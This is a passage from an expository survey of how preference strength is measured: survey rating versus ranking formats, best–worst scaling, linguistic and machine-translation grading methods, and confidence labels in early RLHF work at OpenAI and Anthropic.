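Rankings and ratings gave different results for individual parents. Earlier research had placed parents on a line between those who value conformity (obedience, manners, cleanliness) and those who value self-direction (judgment, curiosity, responsibility). The rankings fitted this pattern. In the ratings, all 13 qualities correlated positively, and parents who rated self-direction highly tended to rate conformity highly too (the two underlying factors correlated at 0.68), probably because some parents rated everything highly. Education, occupation, income, race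 and religion explained 44% of the variation in parents' positions on this line when measured by rankings and 27% when measured by ratings.

Rankings also distort results, because ranks always add up to the same total and a parent who moves one quality up has to move another down. If people ranked 13 qualities at random, the average correlation between two qualities would be −1/12, and with only two qualities it would be −1. Some of the opposition between conformity and self-direction may therefore come from the ranking format. A ranking also can't show that a parent cares strongly about all 13 qualities, just as a comparison between two outputs can't show whether both were excellent or both were terrible.

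*The Measurement of Values for Children* cites earlier studies in which rankings were slightly more stable over time but ratings predicted other variables somewhat better. It also cites an estimate that ranking takes three times as long as rating. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) later argued in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* that ratings are more valid. Because the two formats agreed on average order, either should show which of several chatbots people like best. The choice of format mattered much more at the individual level, and a reward model learns from individual labels.

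### Satisficing and response styles

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, used the same survey to look for the cause of the disagreement. Satisficing is the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough answer instead of searching for the best one. When all 13 qualities are attractive, a respondent can save effort by giving each the same high grade. Of the 468 people who rated, 9.8% gave all 13 qualities the same grade, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. People with less education varied their grades less. The average variance was 0.32 among those who had not finished high school and 0.63 among college graduates.

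Krosnick and Alwin then removed these respondents step by step, starting with those who had graded everything the same. In a model that already allowed for a general tendency to give high grades, the correlation between self-direction and conformity was −0.12 in the full sample and −0.47 after they had removed everyone who gave the same grade to at least eight of the 13 qualities. In a follow-up, *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (1988), they concluded that ranking may be the better method for measuring values.

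This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a respondent who sincerely thinks that all 13 qualities matter equally gives the same answers as one who isn't thinking. Removing both kinds of respondent leaves people who draw contrasts, which partly explains the stronger contrast in the results. Krosnick and Alwin acknowledge that uniform grades can reflect true preferences. They also expected parents to differentiate more than people without children, but found no sign of it.

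Krosnick developed the idea into a broader theory in 1991, in which satisficing becomes more likely as a question gets harder and as the respondent's ability and motivation fall. Besides giving uniform grades, a satisficing respondent may pick the first acceptable option, agree with whatever the interviewer reads out, say "don't know" or answer at random. An annotator who has spent hours comparing long answers on unfamiliar subjects is likely to satisfice, and the easiest way to do so on a strength question is to choose the same label every time.

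Careful people also have response styles, which are stable habits in using a scale. One person avoids the end points and another favors them, whatever the subject. Unlike satisficing, a response style still leaves information about the person's preferences in the labels, but the same label means different things from different people.

### Number of points, labels and the middle option

A longer scale lets people express finer differences, but they may not be able to do so consistently. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) had 149 people, mostly students, rate five aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Everyone used eleven scales, one of each length from 2 to 11 points and one with 101 points. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. Participants also gave the place an overall grade from 0 to 100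 and judged the scales.

| Points on the scale | Correlation with own ratings on the retest | Correlation with overall grade | "Quick to use" (0–100) | "Allowed you to express your feelings adequately" (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 87 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 84 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 82 | 73 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 78 | 73 |
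| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 71 | 79 |

Scales with two to four points did worst, and consistency over time was highest with eight and nine points. But the differences were small, and the scales' correlations with the overall grade did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Respondents answered the same five questions eleven times in one questionnaire, which probably made the scales look more alike than they would in separate use. Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten points.

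A comparison scale divides its points between two directions, so a seven-point scale with a tie in the middle has only three levels of strength on each side, and a five-point scale has two. If the results for restaurants carry over, which is uncertain, the common five-point comparison scale is somewhat short. The best length may also depend on the purpose. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that scores from people and from language models agreed best on a scale from 0 to 5.

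Preston and Colman labeled only the two ends of their scales, "very poor" and "very good". Survey designers often label every point so that respondents don't have to invent a meaning for an unlabeled 3. Labels help only to the extent that respondents understand them the same way, and the meaning of "slightly better" varies from person to person as much as "fairly sure" did in the confidence experiments. A definition such as "better, but I would be content with either answer" leaves less room for interpretation.

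A middle option creates a different problem, because annotators can choose it for different reasons. They may think the outputs are equally good, be unable to tell which is better, or prefer not to work it out. Without a middle option, annotators who have no preference must pick a side, and their picks enter the data as real preferences.

Asking people first whether they have an opinion can change survey results a lot. Krosnick and Alwin describe an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who asked Americans whether Russian leaders really wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations really wanted peace with Israel. When people had to give an opinion, the two answers were strongly related. When the interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion and set aside those who did not, the relationship disappeared. Perhaps the people without opinions had created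 it by giving both questions the same answer. But some people may have said they had no opinion to save effort, so it isn't certain which result is right. An annotation interface could at least offer "equally good" and "can't tell" as separate buttons.

### Making two annotators' labels comparable

Suppose two annotators have the same preferences, equally strong, on five pairs. Annotator X says "better" when the strength is at least 1 and "much better" when it is at least 2.5. Annotator Y uses the same labels at lower thresholds, 0.5 and 1.5.

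| True strength | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's label | slightly better | slightly better | better | better | much better |
| Y's label | slightly better | better | better | much better | much better |

X and Y give different labels to two of the five pairs, although they agree about every output. A common correction is to standardize within annotators by coding the labels as 1, 2 and 3, subtracting each annotator's average and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes an annotator's habit of choosing high or low labels, or of spreading them widely or narrowly. It does not correct for annotators who place the boundaries between labels differently. X's labels average 1.8 and Y's average 2.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.75. For the pair with a strength of 3, X's "much better" becomes 1.6 and Y's becomes 1.1.

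Standardizing also erases real differences. For example, two annotators might use the labels identically, but one receives mostly pairs with large differences and the other mostly pairs with small ones. The first gives four labels of "much better" and one of "better", and the second gives four of "slightly better" and one of "better". After standardizing, "better" becomes −2 for the first annotator and +2 for the second, although both meant the same thing by it. The correction therefore makes sense only if annotators receive similar mixtures of pairs, which a developer can arrange by assigning pairs at random. Even then, standardizing can't distinguish an annotator who cares more about every difference from one who just uses stronger words, and it removes both effects. An annotator who always chose the same label has a standard deviation of zero, so their labels can't be standardized and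 are excluded.

Standardizing an annotator's labels can reverse a preference. Suppose an analyst codes wins for A as positive and wins for B as negative, and an annotator's average is 1.2. Subtracting that average turns "A is slightly better" from +1 into −0.2, a preference for B. The analyst should standardize only the size of the label and put the sign back afterwards.

When one person rates several answers to the same prompt, that person's general leniency does not affect the differences between the ratings. Lambert describes a common way to use such ratings, in which developers pair the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Leniency then cannot change which answer in a pair is preferred, but a rater who gave every answer the same rating supplies no pairs.

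### Best–worst scaling

Best–worst scaling avoids grades while still producing a number for every item. Jordan Louviere introduced it in 1991. The procedure for a list of N items has four steps:

1. The researcher makes between 1.5N and 2N sets of four items, so that each item appears in several sets with different neighbors.
2. An annotator looks at one set and picks the best item and the worst.
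3. Other annotators do the same, usually several for each set.
4. Each item's score is the share of its appearances in which annotators picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst.

If annotators see an item 40 times and pick it as best 22 times and as worst twice, its score is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1.

Picking the best and worst of four items settles five of the six pairs in the set. As *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains, if A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D, which leaves only the order of B and C unknown. Each set has 12 possible answers, so it can yield up to 3.6 bits of information, compared with at most one bit from a comparison of two items.

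Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested best–worst scaling on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Online annotators judged how positive or negative the terms were. For the rating version, 20 people graded each term from −4 to 4. For the best–worst version, ten people judged each of 6,414 sets of terms. Each version used about 64,000 annotations.

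To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly split the annotations in half, computed scores from each half and correlated the two sets of ranks. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much wider for difficult phrases, such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. Individual ratings were also unstable. When annotators rated 180 of the terms a second time, between a few minutes and a few days later, they changed 37% of their answers, by an average of 1.27 points.

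This comparison equalized the number of annotations, but not the effort they required. Best–worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.95 with three annotations per term in each half, where ratings needed ten. But each best–worst annotation involves four terms, so annotators read 12 terms for best–worst scaling and 10 for ratings. Reading a word takes little time, but when the items are long model outputs, reading may take most of the annotator's time, and best–worst scaling could lose its advantage over ratings. It still looks more efficient than judging pairs one by one, because an annotator can settle five pairs by reading four outputs instead of ten. OpenAI's early datasets used rankings of several outputs partly for this kind of efficiency.

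Researchers have begun to apply the method to model outputs. For *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), annotators made 718 judgments, each time picking the sentences with the most and least intense praise from a set of four. *Sycophantic Praise* used the resulting scores as the reference for testing language models on the same task.

*An Introduction to the Application of (Case 1) Best-Worst Scaling* (Louviere, Lings and colleagues, 2013) presents the method as a way to place items on scales with known properties. Those properties depend on a model of the noise in annotators' judgments. If four outputs have true values of 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 0, and annotators never make mistakes, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the gap between the first two outputs looks as large as the gap between the last two. Noisy judgments and varied sets give some information about distance, but only through win rates. Best–worst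 scaling must therefore assume equal noise, as the Bradley–Terry model does, although it removes differences in how annotators use a rating scale.

### Answers without a preference behind them

All these methods assume that people have preferences and report them imperfectly. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse suggested that many people may have none. He compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions the answers were only weakly related from one interview to the next. If people had been changing their minds gradually, answers four years apart should have differed more than answers two years apart. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the difference was barely larger after four years than after two. Converse inferred that a small group held firm opinions and everyone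 else answered more or less at random. Such answers became known as non-attitudes. Critics, including Christopher Achen in 1975, replied that vague questions could produce the same instability in people with real opinions.

The psychologist Paul Slovic described an intermediate case, constructed preferences. People often work out a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Their answer is sincere, but different wording can change it. In experiments on preference reversals, for example, people choose option A over option B but give B the higher number when asked to value each option.

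Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply these ideas to the annotations behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They distinguish three kinds of unreliable answer from genuine preferences. A non-attitude contains no information about values. A constructed preference contains some, but it depends on the circumstances. A measurement artifact comes from a faulty procedure, such as an annotator who misread the task. They propose four tests, which check whether an annotator gives consistent answers

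- when the same item comes up again later,
- when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same,
- when the order of presentation changes,
- across different items that involve the same value.

The tests can't detect an annotator who reliably misunderstands a criterion. Annotators will pass all four whether they take "helpful" to mean "informative" or "emotionally supportive".

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets with scores up to 100. In PRISM, the human feedback dataset with the question about South Africa's president, they found 683 cases in which one annotator scored two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). In 44 of these, the exchanges were identical, and they classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10,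 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, scores for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The share of non-attitudes, 25 of 44, is weak evidence about annotations in general, since all 44 cases were already inconsistent. The classification also depended on whether the content offered any plausible basis for a preference, so an inconsistent score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude almost by definition. The scores were also for single items, not comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between concrete outputs are sometimes easier, and that many reflect stable preferences when one output is clearly better.

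The most consequential result from Ghafouri and colleagues concerns harm ratings. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing very inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data toward leniency. Part of this result may arise because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. An annotator who gives every prompt the same score also passes any test of stability, as would the people who graded all 13 qualities equally in 1980. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators in this way would improve a reward model.

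A strength question helps with empty answers only if annotators use it to show that they have no preference. Some will choose "slightly better" or a tie, and a developer can reduce the noise by giving those labels less weight. But "slightly better" is also the right label for the summary with one spelling mistake, where the preference is weak but almost perfectly reliable. Annotators can also give a constructed preference a strong label, as the two scores for the reactor prompts suggest, and those who satisfice may choose any label.

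Repeated judgments provide better evidence, but several are needed. Suppose annotators repeat 80% of their "slightly better" choices when they see the same pairs again. Perhaps a third of the choices were coin flips, which people repeat half the time, and the rest were firm preferences, which they repeat 95% of the time. Or perhaps every choice was moderately noisy, with an 89% chance of matching the annotator's usual preference. Under both explanations, annotators would also make the same choice three times running for 70% of the pairs. Only with a fourth judgment do the expected results differ. Annotators would split their choices two and two on 13% of pairs if a third of the answers are coin flips, and on 6% if none are. A developer could collect four judgments on a few hundred pairs, spaced far enough apart that annotators don't remember their earlier choices, and estimate how many of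 the answers under each strength label are coin flips.

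## Grading sentences and translations

For decades, linguists and machine translation researchers have asked people to grade pieces of text, a task closer to annotating AI outputs than rating a child's qualities is. Both groups hoped that a finer numerical scale would show how much better one text is than another.

### Magnitude estimation

Stevens, who had classified scales into ordinal, interval and ratio, developed magnitude estimation in the 1950s because the steps on a rating scale can be unequal. A participant gives a reference light a number, such as 10, and rates other lights in proportion, so a light that looks twice as bright gets 20. If people can do this, their answers form a ratio scale with no upper limit and as many steps as they like.

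Average ratings of lights and sounds are proportional to I^a, where I is the physical intensity and a depends on the sense. For brightness, a is about 1/3, so a light needs eight times the intensity to look twice as bright. *What are we estimating* (2016) points out that this power law seems to fit averages over many people better than it fits individuals.

In 1996 the linguists Ellen Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace applied magnitude estimation to acceptability, which is how good or bad a sentence sounds to a native speaker. Linguists had mostly relied on their own informal judgments. Bard and colleagues argued that yes/no answers and short rating scales were too coarse for linguistic theory, and that magnitude estimation could detect finer distinctions, such as how the type of verb affects the choice of auxiliary in Italian. But a sentence has no physical intensity to compare the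 ratings with. Supporters suggested having participants also express their judgments in another form, such as by drawing longer or shorter lines. If the lines and the numbers agree, people are at least being consistent, though both could be distorted in the same way.

### Tests of ratio judgment

The psychologist Louis Narens worked out in 1996 how to test whether people judge ratios. Suppose a participant makes a tone twice as loud as a reference, then makes another tone three times as loud as that one. Commutativity means that tripling first and then doubling gives the same final tone. Multiplicativity means that making a tone six times as loud as the reference in one step also gives that tone.

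People can pass the commutativity test and fail the multiplicativity test. Someone might hear "twice" as multiplying loudness by 1.6, "three times" as multiplying it by 2.2 and "six times" as multiplying it by 4. Applying "twice" and "three times" in either order then multiplies loudness by about 3.5, but "six times" multiplies it by 4. Wolfgang Ellermeier and Günther Faulhammer found this pattern for loudness in 2000. Their participants seem to have judged ratios consistently, but "three times as loud" didn't mean a ratio of three.

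Acceptability judgments did worse, failing even commutativity when Jon Sprouse adapted these tests to sentences in 2011. Schütze and Sprouse (2011) conclude in *Judgment Data* that participants could not compare the acceptability of two sentences as a ratio. This may be because acceptability has no true zero point, so "twice as acceptable" has no clear meaning. Although the scale was unlimited, participants kept returning to a few round numbers, often multiples of five or ten, as if they were using an ordinary rating scale without end points.

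Magnitude estimates could still be more informative than ordinary ratings without being true ratios. *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability* (Weskott and Fanselow, 2011) tested this with German sentences whose word order was either normal or grammatical but unusual. Students judged the same sentences twice, two weeks apart. One group used yes/no answers and a seven-point scale, and another used yes/no answers and magnitude estimation. For each method, Weskott and Fanselow calculated how much of the variation in ratings the word order explained.

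In the first experiment, word order explained between 95% and 98% of the variation with every method. In the second, where the effect was subtler, it explained between 91% and 96%, except in one of the two sets of yes/no answers, where it explained 83%. These figures come from each sentence's average over all participants, so most individual noise had already canceled out. A third experiment, with 24 students and three word orders, also included an analysis by participant, in which word order explained 79% of the variation on the seven-point scale but only 54% with magnitude estimation. Letting participants choose any number had mostly added differences between them that were unrelated to the sentences.

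In *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018) compared how well the methods reproduced their own results on a varied set of sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. The most stable scores came from an ordinary rating scale and from a Thurstone model, which turned people's choices between random pairs of sentences into scores. These two methods also needed fewer participants than the others. Their scores agreed with each other, which suggests that the rating scale's fixed steps had not distorted the results much.

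If only the direction of a preference matters, a plain choice may be the most sensitive method. Sprouse, Carson Schütze and Diogo Almeida tested 148 contrasts from the same journal, each between a sentence that linguists had called acceptable and one they had called worse. The predicted difference was statistically significant for 95% of the contrasts when people chose between the two sentences, 88% when they used a rating scale and 86% when they used magnitude estimation.

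### From rankings to a 0–100 scale

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs a competition in which many systems translate the same texts. In 2006 and 2007 the judges graded each translation from 1 to 5 for adequacy (how much of the original meaning it keeps) and for fluency. From 2008 to 2016 they ranked several translations of the same sentence instead, typically five at a time. Ranking took less effort and judges agreed more often. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best translation was good, or how much better it was than the others.

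Yvette Graham and colleagues proposed direct assessment, in which the judge grades one translation at a time on a continuous scale from 0 to 100. In 2013 they compared such a scale with a five-point scale for judging fluency and found annotators more consistent on the continuous one. WMT adopted direct assessment in 2017 and asked mainly about adequacy, because fluency scores had closely followed adequacy scores.

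Annotators still used the continuous scale in different ways, so WMT standardized each annotator's scores. This could change which system came first. In the 2020 Chinese to English results, DeepMind's system had the highest raw average, 77.96 out of 100, but came sixth after standardization, while VolcTrans moved from fifth to first. Annotators had rated different documents for different systems, so neither ranking is clearly correct.

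Direct assessment also became harder to rely on as translations improved. In 2018 a Microsoft team claimed that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news, because direct assessment showed no significant difference between the machine translations and professional ones. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) questions the use of bilingual crowd workers as raters and the rating of sentences in isolation. An annotator who sees one sentence at a time can't notice that a name or pronoun contradicts the previous sentence.

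### Counting errors

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, replaced the overall grade with a list of errors. They adapted Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for classifying translation errors. Professional translators read whole documents, highlighted each error, and gave it a category (such as mistranslation or grammar) and a severity. A fixed formula turned the errors into a score:

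- A major error costs 5 points.
- A minor error costs 1 point, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation.
- A passage too garbled to analyze costs 25 points.

Annotators marked at most five errors per segment (usually a sentence), so scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation to 25.

Freitag and colleagues regraded ten translations each of the WMT 2020 test sets for English to German and Chinese to English, including some by human translators. To separate the effect of the format from the effect of expertise, they also had both crowd workers and professionals grade the same translations on a plain scale from 0 to 6. These are the ranks of six of the ten English-to-German translations:

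| Translation | WMT direct assessment | 0–6 scale, crowd workers | 0–6 scale, professionals | MQM, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P (free paraphrase) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Under MQM, every human translation ranked above every machine translation. The free paraphrase had ranked last under direct assessment, probably because annotators with less expertise prefer literal translations that are easy to check. For Chinese to English, the two methods' rankings were negatively correlated.

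Most of this improvement came from using professional annotators, since they ranked the systems in nearly the same order on the plain 0–6 scale as with error counting. Error counting did show a wider gap between human and machine translations, and it separated some systems that were almost level on the 0–6 scale. The two methods agreed much less about single segments, where their rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was only about 0.5, than about whole systems.

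The MQM formula makes the sizes of differences look more objective than they are. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and separating the systems. They did not measure whether readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one.

Annotators also differed in strictness. For English to German, the strictest annotator deducted 23% more points than average and the most lenient 15% fewer. For Chinese to English, the range was from 26% more to 29% fewer. Freitag and colleagues handled this by having each annotator grade all ten translations of a document, instead of standardizing the scores. Strictness therefore had little effect on how the translations ranked.

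The main drawback was cost. A reliable ranking took about 950 graded segments per system for English to German and about 3,700 for Chinese to English. Trained MQM annotators can cost twice as much as ordinary translators and are hard to find for some languages. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) estimates that MQM can cost up to ten times as much per segment as direct assessment. WMT used MQM from 2021 to test automatic metrics, but its main competition kept direct assessment and added fuller descriptions of the points on the scale in 2022.

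### Error span annotation

Kocmi and colleagues designed error span annotation (ESA) as a cheaper compromise. The annotator marks each faulty span of text as a minor or major error, without specifying its type, and then grades the whole segment from 0 to 100 with the marked errors still visible.

The final grade avoids some faults of MQM's fixed formula. MQM deducts 10 points for a translation with two major errors, but 20 for one that is equally bad and twice as long. The formula can also count one mistake twice. In one of Kocmi and colleagues' examples, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data. This made two separate words wrong, and the annotator marked both but could still grade the sentence 70.

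To test ESA, Kocmi and colleagues had annotators regrade WMT 2023 translations from English to German by 12 systems and one human. One group used ESA and another used MQM, and the original MQM scores from WMT served as the reference. Both groups ranked 74 of the 78 pairs of translators in the same order as the reference, and direct assessment did worse. The typical ESA annotator took 34 seconds per segment, and the typical MQM annotator took 49. MQM annotators also earned twice the hourly wage, so ESA cost roughly a third as much in pay.

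Agreement was generally higher with ESA than with MQM. The correlation between two groups' scores for the same segments was 0.48 for ESA and 0.28 for MQM. When the same annotators repeated the task two months later, the correlation with their earlier scores was 0.40 for ESA and 0.19 for MQM. Kocmi and colleagues report higher agreement for ESA on every measure, but in their own figures, Kendall's τ for repeated judgments was lower for ESA (0.15) than for MQM (0.21). The comparison between groups also put MQM at a disadvantage, because its two groups had used different software and seen the translations in a different order.

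It is less clear that marking errors improved the grades. The direct assessment scores came from a separate campaign with different annotators, so the study never compared similar people grading with and without marking errors first. Kocmi and colleagues also inserted random words into some translations to check annotators' attention. ESA annotators graded the original higher than the damaged version in 86% of cases but marked the damage in only 56%, so some evidently lowered the grade for a fault they had not marked.

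Different groups also marked very different numbers of errors. One ESA group marked an average of 0.45 per segment and the other marked 1.00, yet the second group gave slightly higher grades (84.5 on average, against 81.8). The original MQM annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment, more than six times as many as the MQM group in the new study. For single segments, no method agreed closely with the reference. Kendall's τ was 0.23 and 0.25 for the two ESA groups, 0.21 for direct assessment and 0.19 for the new MQM scores. Individual grades were very noisy, but averaging them over many segments produced reliable rankings of systems.

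WMT switched to ESA in 2024, with professional translators as annotators, and used it again in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition with 60 systems, including 24 language models and online services that the organizers had added. Professional annotators evaluated half of the 30 language pairs, two with MQM and the others with ESA. The organizers also selected harder texts, since easy ones leave few errors to find. They circulated an automatic ranking before the human results were ready, but the human ranking remained the official one. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that the automatic ranking may favor systems that generate several translations and use an automatic score to choose among them.

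### Marking errors in AI outputs

This history suggests that replacing "slightly better" and "much better" with a scale from 0 to 100 would not by itself produce cardinal data about preferences between AI outputs. A more promising change is to have the same annotator mark the errors in both outputs before choosing a strength label, so that the label refers to specific errors that a second annotator can check.

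In the earlier example of a summary with a spelling mistake and a plan with a hidden flaw, win rates made the spelling mistake look like the larger difference. An annotator using the MQM weights would deduct 1 point for the spelling mistake and 5 for the flaw, correctly treating the flaw as more serious. This works only if the annotator finds the flaw, which requires expertise and time. A developer would also have to choose the weights, or let annotators give an overall grade as in ESA.

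A translator can check every phrase against the original text, but many AI outputs have nothing comparable to check against. Two poems may contain no errors, and one answer may be better than another because it includes a useful idea. Annotators could mark strengths as well as errors, but would probably agree less about which passages to mark.

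## Confidence labels and rankings at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2017 to 2022

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic developed most of the current method for training language models on human comparisons. Their annotators reported ties, confidence, long rankings and preference strength, but the researchers trained the reward models almost entirely on which output annotators preferred.

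### Ties as 50/50 targets

The method began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between two video clips, each one or two seconds long. Annotators could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. Survey researchers recommend separating "equally good" from "can't tell" in this way.

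Christiano and colleagues discarded the pairs that annotators couldn't compare. They turned every other answer into a target μ for the first clip, which was 1 if it won, 0 if it lost and 0.5 for a tie. With Δ as the first clip's reward minus the second's, the loss is

−μ ln σ(Δ) − (1 − μ) ln σ(−Δ)

If μ is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. If μ is 0.5, the loss is lowest (0.69) when the rewards are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training on a tie moves the rewards closer together. Christiano and colleagues noted that ties give the reward model a lot of information as long as they are not too common.

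A target of 0.5 gives the right win rate both for two clips that annotators consider equally good and for two clips that split annotators into equal groups with strong opposing preferences. The reward difference is zero in both cases, although annotators are indifferent only in the first.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some careless errors even when the choice is obvious. The predicted probability then becomes 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05, which stays between 5% and 95%. A single careless click therefore adds at most 3.0 to the loss, whereas under the plain Bradley–Terry model it adds about 10 when the reward difference is 10.

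OpenAI's and Anthropic's later losses for language models omitted the tie target and the allowance for random answers. The formula with μ remained in use because it accepts any probability between 0 and 1 and is therefore the basis for training on soft labels.

### Confidence on a nine-point scale

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. In early experiments, the researchers asked people for an absolute score, but people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. The researchers then had annotators pick the best of four outputs, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of these choices, against 25% by guessing. They agreed with the hired annotators on only 46% of choices between summaries. The resulting summaries mostly copied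 whole sentences from the original. The annotators liked them, perhaps because some treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised their annotators much more closely than the previous project had, and collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they thought each one meant. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale that recorded both which one they preferred and how confident they were that it was better, with indifference in the middle.

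Annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on one well-studied subset, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the project, annotators' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, so many of their disagreements probably arose because one of them had overlooked something, although discussion can also produce conformity.

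Stiennon and colleagues did not report agreement at each confidence level. The closest substitute comes from Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, who reproduced the project and measured how often their reward models predicted the annotators' picks. These are the results for their largest reward model:

| Steps from the middle of the scale | Levels | Accuracy at the lower level | Accuracy at the higher level |
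|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 6 | 58.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 3 and 7 | 67.4% | 65.5% |
| 3 | 2 and 8 | 71.8% | 70.4% |
| 4 | 1 and 9 | 79.5% | 76.5% |

Huang and colleagues read level 1 as very low confidence and were puzzled by its high accuracy. A simpler explanation, which fits both the symmetry and the original description of the scale, is that levels 1 and 9 both mean the labeler was sure, but preferred different summaries. A developer who removed the low numbers from the dataset would lose some of its most predictable labels.

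The reward model was trained only on which summary annotators picked, yet it predicted their confident picks much better than their unsure ones. The confidence ratings were therefore informative, but this doesn't show that they would improve training. Annotators are probably most confident when one summary is clearly better, and the reward model may already give the two summaries very different scores in those cases.

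### A threshold for each annotator

Because annotators use a confidence scale differently, Stiennon and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each one:

1. The researchers judged some of the same comparisons as the annotator.
2. They measured how often the annotator's picks matched theirs at different levels of confidence.
3. They chose the confidence level above which they expected the annotator's labels to match theirs 80% of the time on average.
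4. They kept only labels above that level in the validation set, the held-out comparisons that they used to choose between reward models.

Suppose two annotators use all four degrees of confidence equally often and agree with the researchers at these rates:

| Steps from the middle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator P | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Annotator Q | 55% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

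P's labels of two steps or more average 80% agreement with the researchers, so the researchers keep three quarters of P's labels. Q's labels reach 80% only at the end of the scale, so the researchers keep one quarter of them. The cutoff corrects for Q's overconfidence, but because it applies to an average, P's two-step labels pass even though they match the researchers only 70% of the time.

The procedure can't improve an annotator's sensitivity. If someone agrees with the researchers 72% of the time at every confidence level, no cutoff reaches 80% agreement, so all their labels are discarded. The cutoffs are also uncertain unless the researchers judge many pairs. With 50 shared comparisons, an agreement rate of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

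The researchers' own verdicts were noisy. A label that matches them 80% of the time agrees with them more often than a second researcher usually would, so the filter must have selected for easy pairs. The evidence that a reward model chosen this way works therefore comes mainly from pairs where one summary is clearly better.

Filtering still makes sense for choosing between reward models, because wrong labels shrink the measured accuracy gap between them. If a label is right with probability q, and the reward models' errors are unrelated to the labeling errors, a true gap of d is measured as d(2q − 1). A five-point gap appears as 2.3 points when 73% of labels are right and as 3 points when 80% are, as in the filtered set, so the filtered set needs only about 60% as many comparisons to distinguish the two models equally well.

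### Confidence and the training loss

Stiennon and colleagues did not use labelers' confidence in the training loss. They minimized −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward model's score for the preferred summary minus its score for the other, so a hesitant choice counted as much as a certain one. Huang and colleagues note that every comparison in the released validation set has a confidence level, but that the level is optional in the training set, which is consistent with the loss not using it.

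Stiennon and colleagues tried filtering the training data with their cutoffs. Labels below the cutoff improved the reward model less than labels above it, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing annotators with poor agreement didn't help either.

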